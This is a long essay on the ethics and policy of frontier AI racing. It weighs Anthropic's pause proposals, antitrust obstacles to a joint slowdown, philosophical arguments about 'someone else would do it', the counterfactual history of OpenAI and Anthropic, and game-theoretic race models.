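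Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded in October to criticism of the company's leaked draft bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic would like to see become law. Cimino also said that Amodei's ideas for slowing development were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz objects that a company that circulates a bill is showing legislators what it would settle for.

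### When building might be excusable

Nate Soares, who writes as So8res, signed the statement, but his own essay does not condemn building outright. The leaders of AI companies say they have to take part in the race because they cannot stop it. Soares argues that anyone who uses that excuse must do everything in their power to change the situation that supposedly forces them to build.

This would first require developers to speak plainly about the danger, since governments are unlikely to stop one that its creators play down. Soares complains about a September interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, a question Hubinger had recently answered with a clear yes. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic.

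"Everything in your power" is a hard standard to apply because a company and its critics can always disagree about whether it could have done more. Saunders's principles, which he wrote while California was debating an AI safety bill called SB 1047, are easier to check. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be wrong on the grounds that it is better for you to win than for someone else to. By that definition, a company can be racing even if it doesn't cause anyone else to speed up.

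Some of Saunders's principles say how a company should decide whether to take a grave risk. It should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can get, and at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. It also needs overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh the harm, with independent reviewers to check for bias. Saunders thought that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harm would not be enough, but that ten times might be. In the risk comparison, a careful company on the favourable figures could add as much as 5.25 points of risk and still break even. Requiring benefits ten times as large as the harm would reduce that limit to about half a point.

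Other principles are that a company should write down in advance when it would stop racing and have a real plan for doing so. Saunders did not think an AI company could realistically send everyone home, but it could stop trying to make its models more capable and work on products and reliability, which would still bring in money. The critic CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that its plan is very different. On this reading, Anthropic will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and only then pause and use its lead for safety research.

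Saunders also wants companies to find out how close their rivals are, so that they do not race their "own shadow". A competitor just behind the leader may have got there by copying it, and may be unable to overtake it. If so, the leader can slow down without losing its place. Saunders says companies should try to negotiate even if they expect to fail, because trying does little harm compared with racing.

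Someone who cannot uphold these principles should usually leave, and Saunders left OpenAI. He was uneasy that its chief executive would remain the main judge of whether a dangerous model was safe enough to release, while a safety group could only advise. He also saw no serious attempt to uphold his principles on racing, though he later gave the company partial credit for one unsuccessful attempt at an alternative. He thought the promise in its Charter to stop competing was mostly unrealistic.

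Saunders was milder about Anthropic but still critical. The company had persuaded California's legislators to remove from SB 1047 a proposed state office of AI experts, which he thought could have represented the public in high-risk decisions. He credited Anthropic with some good faith for reconsidering the bill after amendments.

### What Anthropic has offered

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and mentioned agreements on nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, did not think the call was genuine. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Three months later, Musk publicly welcomed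 Amodei's proposal to slow down.

Amodei made that proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Under his three-step plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

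The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking on its own. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he said the company had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily. The table lists these offers alongside the conditions that critics have proposed.

| Condition | What it would require | What Anthropic has offered |
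|---|---|---|
| An exit plan | Written triggers for stopping, and other work for staff to move to | A statement that it would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, and that it expects to pause if rivals verifiably do |
| Shared decisions | A say for people with no stake in the company | Outside evaluators who check its practices and report incidents |
| Alternatives to racing | Serious negotiation with rivals and governments | Public proposals for industry-wide and international coordination |
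| Binding law | Support for limits on itself and its rivals | A draft bill without limits on pace, then a proposal in November that includes them |
| Restraint before others agree | An immediate end to the pursuit of recursive self-improvement | A pause in the general release of new advanced models |

The evaluators are the most concrete of these offers, and Anthropic has begun working with them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator can usefully report a problem at Anthropic, but the company still decides what to do about it. Karpf also remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing.

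Anthropic's offers are weakest on stopping. In June it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is a forecast rather than a promise. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would require specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A company can refuse to stop alone and still publish the exact terms on which it would stop with others. It would give up little by doing so unless its rivals accepted, and they and their governments would have something definite to respond to.

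Anthropic argues that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide. The Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says Anthropic should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Amodei now asks for a law as well, but would keep developing in the meantime. He presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes it easier for companies to accept, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that they are doing everything in their power.

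### Competition law and a joint slowdown

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to limit output is a standard example, and that a joint pause looks very much like one.

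The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to stop together, a court may treat it as illegal *per se*. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

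Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also prove that an agreement exists.

Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

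On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

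Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of a binding deal. But the suit shows why a company might hesitate to discuss the details with its rivals, and officials have not been encouraging. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors.

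This suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies to go slower could also protect their profits. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption and favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. In an earlier Lawfare article, he proposed that regulators announce that they will judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason. Even that may be unnecessary if existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation, a question debated in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

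Competition law is therefore an obstacle to a private pact, but it explains only part of what Anthropic has not done. Under that law, a company can still slow down on its own, publish its own conditions for stopping, speak plainly about the danger or ask Congress for limits. Companies could also slow down together if Congress required it, because obeying a statute is not conspiracy. Until Congress passes such a requirement, Anthropic's main reason for not stopping is that others would continue without it.

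## Does it matter morally that someone else would do it?

Suppose Anthropic is right that its rivals would build the same systems just as soon if it stopped. It would still take a further argument to show that it is morally permissible for Anthropic to build them too. Philosophers have argued about this step since the 1970s, mostly using examples about weapons.

### George's job offer

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will not go away if George refuses, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the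 research along faster. He is offering to help George partly because the other chemist's zeal alarms him.

A consequentialist judges acts by how good their outcomes are, and a utilitarian is a kind of consequentialist who measures outcomes by people's happiness or welfare. Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and it makes no difference whether they or someone else causes a harm. Williams called this negative responsibility.

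Williams thought utilitarianism left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. Opposition to chemical and biological weapons is one of the commitments George's life is built on. A utilitarian expects him to set it aside because, given another man's ambitions, refusing the job would lead to a worse outcome. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense", since it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from. He concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

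But he did not think integrity settles every case. In his other example, a traveller, Jim, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should do it. But if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because the soldiers would still be the ones who chose to kill.

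A consequentialist can answer that George puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Jonathan Glover developed this reply in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He argued that people can overrule a moral feeling on reflection without losing their integrity. For example, an atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, but is right to ignore the guilt. Glover also thought we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire someone who cannot bring himself to shoot a villager and still think he made the wrong choice.

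Williams's argument explains why George may refuse, but it gives no reason to think the keen rival would act wrongly. The rival has no objection to the weapons, so he would lose no integrity by making them.

### Differences that are easy to miss

Glover saw that the replaceability argument could excuse even working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody will always be willing to do it. But he was a consequentialist and accepted that if an act really makes no difference, its effects can't make it wrong. So he looked for effects that people overlook.

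A scientist who turns down weapons work can instead do useful research that the person who takes the job might never have done. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist could instead take the job and work as slowly as possible without getting sacked, but Glover doubted that many people could keep up such a lie for years without becoming dishonest in the rest of their lives. He admitted that these side effects do not always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to accept.

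Other effects seem to vanish because they are spread thinly. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers have again lost all their food. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each contribution counts as a fraction of the total harm, so each bandit is still responsible for one lunch.

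### True of each person and false of the group

Dividing the harm among the people who cause it works in the case of the lunches, but not when the harm is a single death. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him.

| | Y shoots | Y does not shoot |
|---|---|---|
| **X shoots** | The man dies | The man dies |
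| **X does not shoot** | The man dies | The man lives |

X and Y can each truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. He would have lived only if both had held back. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms no one.

Without a limit, this principle would imply that bystanders acted wrongly. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could together have prevented the harm, which leaves Astaire out.

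Under the same rule, a person who kills sometimes does nothing wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it, because X's poison would soon have killed the man anyway and Y's act would save someone. The two shooters have no such defence, because each relies on the other's wrongdoing to excuse his own.

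George's situation is different again, because his rival has not done anything yet and is only waiting for the job. Parfit's principle is about people who act together, so it does not directly condemn George for accepting. It applies more easily to a whole workforce. Suppose a weapons laboratory needs ten chemists, and only twelve in the country are willing and able to do the work. If one or two refuse, the laboratory can still fill every post. Each chemist can then correctly say that refusing alone would make no difference, even though any three could leave a post empty by refusing together.

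Parfit concluded from cases in which people need to coordinate that someone can do the best thing they could do alone and still fail to do what they ought. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade it to. Soares similarly tells AI developers to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build. Sterri and Skjelbred, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, apply the idea to employees and suggest that the most effective path to surviving AI "may run through worker movements". A company can replace one researcher who quits much more easily than it can replace a large part of its staff.

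### Three claims in one excuse

People who say "someone else would do it" may be making any of three claims:

- The act causes no extra harm.
- The agent is not to blame for the harm.
- The act is permitted.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Neither of Parfit's shooters caused an extra death, yet both acted impermissibly and are to blame. We might also excuse someone who did real harm under threat from a gunman who was holding their children. People who rely on the replaceability argument usually offer evidence that an act does no extra harm, then assume that it is permissible and blameless.

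### The arms dealer

Politicians often defend selling weapons by arguing that someone else would sell them anyway. In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that the result of closing Britain's defence industry would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", according to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*. After police in Hong Kong used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, remarked that they could have bought it from the United States.

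The claim that the sales add no harm is harder to establish than these remarks suggest. Christensen points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that another seller must be able to supply the same weapons, in the same quantities, at the same time and for no more money. If the British product is cheaper, the regime has money left over and may spend it on more weapons. The British government has also issued licences that set no limit on quantity and require no record of value, so it does not know how much it has allowed companies to sell and can hardly know that the sales made no difference.

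Christensen also identifies a harm that a substitute seller would not have caused. People who learn that a foreign government has armed their oppressors may reasonably take this as a sign that it cares little about their lives. Each new seller adds another insult, even if the number of weapons stays the same. This harm is small compared with the harm the weapons do, but it is enough for a consequentialist to object to a sale that brings no offsetting benefits.

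Even if a sale makes no material difference, the dealer may still be to blame. Christensen describes an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which happens to show that the sale will change nothing. The official was lucky, but was also reckless with other people's lives. Much also depends on what the seller would have done if the sale had made a difference. Someone who sells only when it will change nothing shows some concern for the victims. A dealer who would have sold anyway cannot claim to have sold because it would do no extra harm.

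Whether the sale is permitted depends more on moral theory. Christensen cites a version of Jim's case by the philosopher Victor Tadros. In it, the soldier plans to kill only one villager, and if Jim does it for him, Jim gets some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, yet Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill. Jim has to kill the villager to get his reward, while an arms dealer keeps the money even if rebels blow up the weapons on the day they arrive. So the dealer may foresee the deaths without intending them.

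Even so, the dealer profits from people's vulnerability. Christensen calls this exploitation and thinks the objection has promise, though his main argument rests on the insult to the victims. A strict consequentialist would not count exploitation as a wrong in itself. Most other people would want the dealer to give a reason for selling besides the money, and "someone else would have sold them" is not one.

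### The doctor who goes in to soften it

A doctor who works with an abusive institution to protect its victims has a reason besides the fact that someone else would do the work. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin examined such cases in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, and argue that it is wrong in itself but can still be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

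Lepora and Millum (2011), in *The Tortured Patient*, had already addressed this question in medicine. Suppose a state is going to amputate a prisoner's limb as a punishment. The prisoner is better off if a surgeon does it under anaesthetic than if an untrained official does it in a public square. A surgeon who agrees to do it is complicit in torture, but Lepora and Millum think she may still be right to agree.

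Lepora and Millum hold that complicity comes in degrees, depending on how much a person's actions can be expected to help the wrongdoer and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's aims. For example, two psychologists might examine a prisoner, knowing that the torturers will read their notes. One records an extreme fear of spiders, while the other writes only that the prisoner has an anxiety disorder. Both notes are accurate, but the first helps the torturers far more. To illustrate the role of aims, Lepora and Millum return to George, who they think acts better by taking the weapons job as a last resort to pay his bills than a colleague who takes it to make chemical warfare more effective.

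A doctor in this position should weigh the consequences, the patient's wishes and how complicit she would be. If she takes part, she should keep her complicity as small as she can. Their historical example is Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German war effort and who used his standing with the Nazis to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers. He was complicit, but they think he would have been wrong to stop.

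The surgeon's defence looks very different from the dealer's on the three claims. She can say that she reduced the harm, not just that she added none. She accepts some responsibility for taking part, and she argues that her act was permitted because of the good it did for the person she operated on.

The political philosopher Henry Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts that it can sometimes be right to contribute to wrongdoing without sharing its purpose. But he doubts that this justifies a doctor taking part in a modern torture programme. The CIA's methods relied on disorienting prisoners, so a doctor could not trust what a prisoner seemed to want. The authorities would not let one doctor get to know a prisoner well. Above all, Shue argues, their control was too complete for a doctor to do anything the programme did not require.

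The same objection applies to anyone who joins an institution to make it gentler. They need enough freedom to act differently from whoever would otherwise have taken the job. Without that freedom, the institution gains their skill and reputation but behaves as it did before.

### Why "less harmfully" is the stronger plea

"The same harm would happen anyway" is at most an answer to an objection. If it is true, the victims have no reason to care who does the harm, but the agent still needs a reason to do it. "I would do it less harmfully" is such a reason, and one that the people at risk can accept themselves. The villagers beg Jim to take the captain's offer, and Schindler's workers asked him to keep his position. Nobody would beg Jim to carry out a killing that would happen anyway just so that he could earn jelly beans.

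Claiming to do less harm than a replacement would also commits a person to more than saying that someone else would do it anyway. The claim has to be true, which requires an honest comparison with whoever would take their place. It also has to stay true, so a doctor who finds that she can no longer protect anyone has lost her reason for staying. An arms dealer with a ready substitute never loses his excuse in this way, because it applies however badly he behaves.

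The older chemist was making the stronger plea to George, that refusing would make things worse, since the rival would have worked harder. The case still seems doubtful, partly because George could reduce the harm only by doing his job badly, and Glover explained how hard that would be to keep up. In the risk comparison, the stronger plea corresponds to the gap between *r*, the risk if a rival gets there first, and *c*, the risk if the careful company does.

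### Profit, and people who never agreed

Lepora and Millum argue that the prospect of pay or promotion gives a doctor who works with torturers "no justification for complicity at all", but that a credible threat to her life or her family may excuse her. George falls somewhere in between, since he needs the wage to relieve hardship at home.

Taking payment does not necessarily make an otherwise good act wrong. A surgeon who spares a prisoner agony does so whether or not she is paid. Christensen distinguishes a funeral director, who earns a living from death by easing the grief it causes, from an arms dealer, who earns money by making the victims' situation possible. What the agent does with the money might matter too. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) applied replaceability to career choice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. On this approach, an altruist in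 a highly paid job can give away much of the salary, which the person who would otherwise have had the job probably would not do.

Profit weakens the evidence more, because the person making the comparison stands to gain from the answer. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, an employee with shares in the company said the value of those shares barely affected their decisions. Another reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff in cash instead of shares. That would remove one source of bias, but he noted that people may also fear for their salaries.

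The absence of consent is a more serious problem. Christensen notes that many philosophers who would let Jim shoot one of the twenty villagers would not let him kill someone in the next village, whom nobody was planning to kill, even if the captain offered to spare all twenty in return. So the defense that one is doing less harm is strongest when the people who bear the risk were already in danger and stand to gain from the act, and weaker when the act puts new people at risk.

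In an online debate about Anthropic, one critic wrote that if several people are planning to murder Bob, that doesn't permit you to murder him yourself using a method slightly less likely to work. A defender of building frontier AI thought a surgeon was a better comparison, because a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on someone who is already dying. The critic replied that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

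Neither the murderer nor the surgeon is quite the right comparison. Unlike murderers, AI developers do not want the people they endanger to die. Surgeons sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and would presumably agree, but AI developers can ask the public through legislatures, however slowly, and abide by the answer. A legislature's approval would not give them every individual's consent, but a developer that works to avoid such a decision has a much weaker claim to be acting on the public's behalf. Even Carlsmith thinks private firms should not have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger.

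The critic in the online debate also objected to taking the danger as given. A general who insists that war is inevitable and asks only how to win it quickly would never accept responsibility for starting one. A developer who is certain that someone will soon build dangerous AI can escape responsibility in the same way, even if the forecast is wrong.

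## Would others have built it anyway, and as soon?

"Someone else would build it" works as a defence only if others would build powerful AI about as soon, and as carelessly as the developer fears. It is not enough that someone would build it eventually, because researchers could use each year of delay to learn to make the systems safe. A rival that finished four years later, after using the time well, might be no more dangerous than the company that wanted to beat it. If a company's entry shortens the time for safety research, that loss counts towards *d*, the danger its entry adds for everyone.

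### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

In a May 2015 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not", according to Tom's Hardware. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman went straight from claiming that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped to proposing a new laboratory, and did not discuss in the email how much sooner a second laboratory would make AI arrive.

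The later emails show how the founders competed. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show that the lab was serious.

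In January 2016 a correspondent warned OpenAI's founders that publishing all their research could make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI raised salaries and added urgency, and both plausibly sped up the field, but the emails can't show by how much. Many of the people OpenAI wanted were already doing similar work at Google or Facebook, and Google might have pushed just as hard without a new rival.

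### The people who left to found Anthropic

Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and that seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them. The field gained a competitor, but OpenAI may have slowed for a while because it lost the people who had led the work on GPT-3. Nobody has measured the net effect.

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the founders believed models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them, and that this alone would not give the models good values. He said they were "among the first believers" in the first idea. He told Perrigo that AI is made from simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money".

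These remarks are consistent if they refer to different periods. Before anyone had shown that scaling up models worked, few people would have spent heavily on it, and a team that stayed out would have been hard to replace. After GPT-3, almost any rich company could follow. The claim that others will build it anyway has become more accurate over time, partly because of work by people who now rely on that claim.

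### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's decision not to release its first chatbot is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Perrigo dates the decision to the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing instead of launching publicly. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the industry. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

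Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast interview that he had feared a release would push other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks, NDTV reported. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision to hold back "very commercially expensive". Perrigo thought it had probably cost the company billions of dollars.

This episode is good evidence that one company's restraint could not prevent a chatbot race. Anthropic held Claude back in the summer, and a competitor released a similar product within months. Anthropic's decision may have delayed the rush by about three months.

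But the competitor, OpenAI, was the company that Anthropic's founders had just left, and it was building on models they had helped to create. Their absence in 2022 made little difference partly because of the work they had done by 2020. One participant in an online debate gave a probability of about 30%, without proof, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about Claude. If so, Claude sped up OpenAI's work even though Anthropic had not yet released it.

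We also can't infer from the delay what would have happened if OpenAI had held back too, or if Anthropic had stopped training models altogether. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". ChatGPT's early release also had some benefit for safety, because it alerted regulators to dangers that he had worried about for years.

### From following to leading

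In March 2023 Anthropic said it left most of its capabilities research unpublished because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

A year later Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Critics say that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward. People who know the company disagree about how widely this was said there. Anthropic's practice clearly changed, but it is less clear that the company broke its word, because the 2023 statement contains no promise to stay behind the frontier.

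A leading model shows competitors what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more. But the race that followed ChatGPT was already well under way when Claude 3 came out in March 2024, and the model's effect is hard to separate from everything else that was driving the race.

The evidence about 2026 is better because it comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which he said was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company where this is happening is speeding up the field, even if others are contributing as much.

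### A few researchers, or many close behind

Some critics think a handful of people made most of the difference. In the same online debate, one of them argued that breakthroughs at the large laboratories often came from small teams whose direction was unpopular until it worked. This critic gave the example of Alec Radford, whose work at OpenAI led to the GPT models, and doubted that someone else would have had the idea a month later if Radford had not pursued it.

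Another participant guessed that powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. The participant gave the example of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Many researchers had been experimenting with similar methods, but they put vast resources into them only after OpenAI showed an impressive working version.

The o1 example also supports the opposite view, since an idea that many people are already trying does not depend on any one of them. According to one of the emails from the Musk case, 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. If so, rare insight matters less than money and chips, which several companies have plenty of.

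When two groups independently make the same discovery at about the same time, the world would have lost little time without one of them. Claude and ChatGPT appeared within months of each other, but their developers were not independent. AI companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and study each other's products, so a company can stay close behind by learning from the leader's work.

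Present-day measures of the gap have the same problem. Amodei put Anthropic's lead with Mythos at several months in October 2026, while CA23 predicts a lead of less than one month. In either case, a rival would soon match any particular model that Anthropic declined to build. But these leads measure how quickly rivals catch up with an existing model, so they don't show when rivals would have reached the same point alone.

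The same is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The participant who guessed five to ten years thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes such models, was largely following the three big laboratories. If so, the gap between open and closed models would be weak evidence of what DeepSeek could do without those laboratories.

If one company decided today not to build a particular model, someone else would probably build it almost as soon. That is much more doubtful for the people who proved that scale worked, and most doubtful for the safety-minded founders of all three companies taken together. Like Parfit's two shooters, each of these founders can say that the others would have carried on.

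### A race in which precautions cost speed

The history cannot show how rivals would have behaved with fewer competitors, but a mathematical model can at least make the reasoning explicit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.

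A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In this example, two teams compete, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. The table shows what one team can expect if it changes its safety level while the other team's stays the same.

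| Other team's safety | This team's safety | Chance this team wins | What this team can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 59.5% | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40.5% | 0.243 |

When the other team is completely safe, a team can gain by cutting corners. Both teams have this incentive, so both lower their safety level until it reaches 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its own level alone (a Nash equilibrium). Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, so each team's expected benefit is half what it was at the start.

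The general formula for *n* teams comes from balancing two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects cancel when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety.

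Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With *µ* still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
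| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Knowing more about capabilities increases it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

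Enmity in this sense is close to what OpenAI's founders felt. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, even though DeepMind's founders also worried about safety. Someone who starts a laboratory for that reason adds a team with high enmity to the race. In the model, with *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

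However, all the teams in this model have the same attitudes, so none can be more careful than the others. The model also includes only the order in which teams finish, not when AI arrives, so it can't be used to test whether an extra team would make AI arrive sooner.

### How much time an extra laboratory takes away

The economist Li Gan assigns dates to such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which considers the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Speeding up improves its chance of commercial leadership, but it takes into account only its own share of the danger it adds.

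| Competing laboratories | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third laboratory takes away almost ten months and adds 22 percentage points of risk. This increase is far larger than the 5.25 points a careful company could add under the favourable figures in the risk comparison, though those figures start from a much lower risk.

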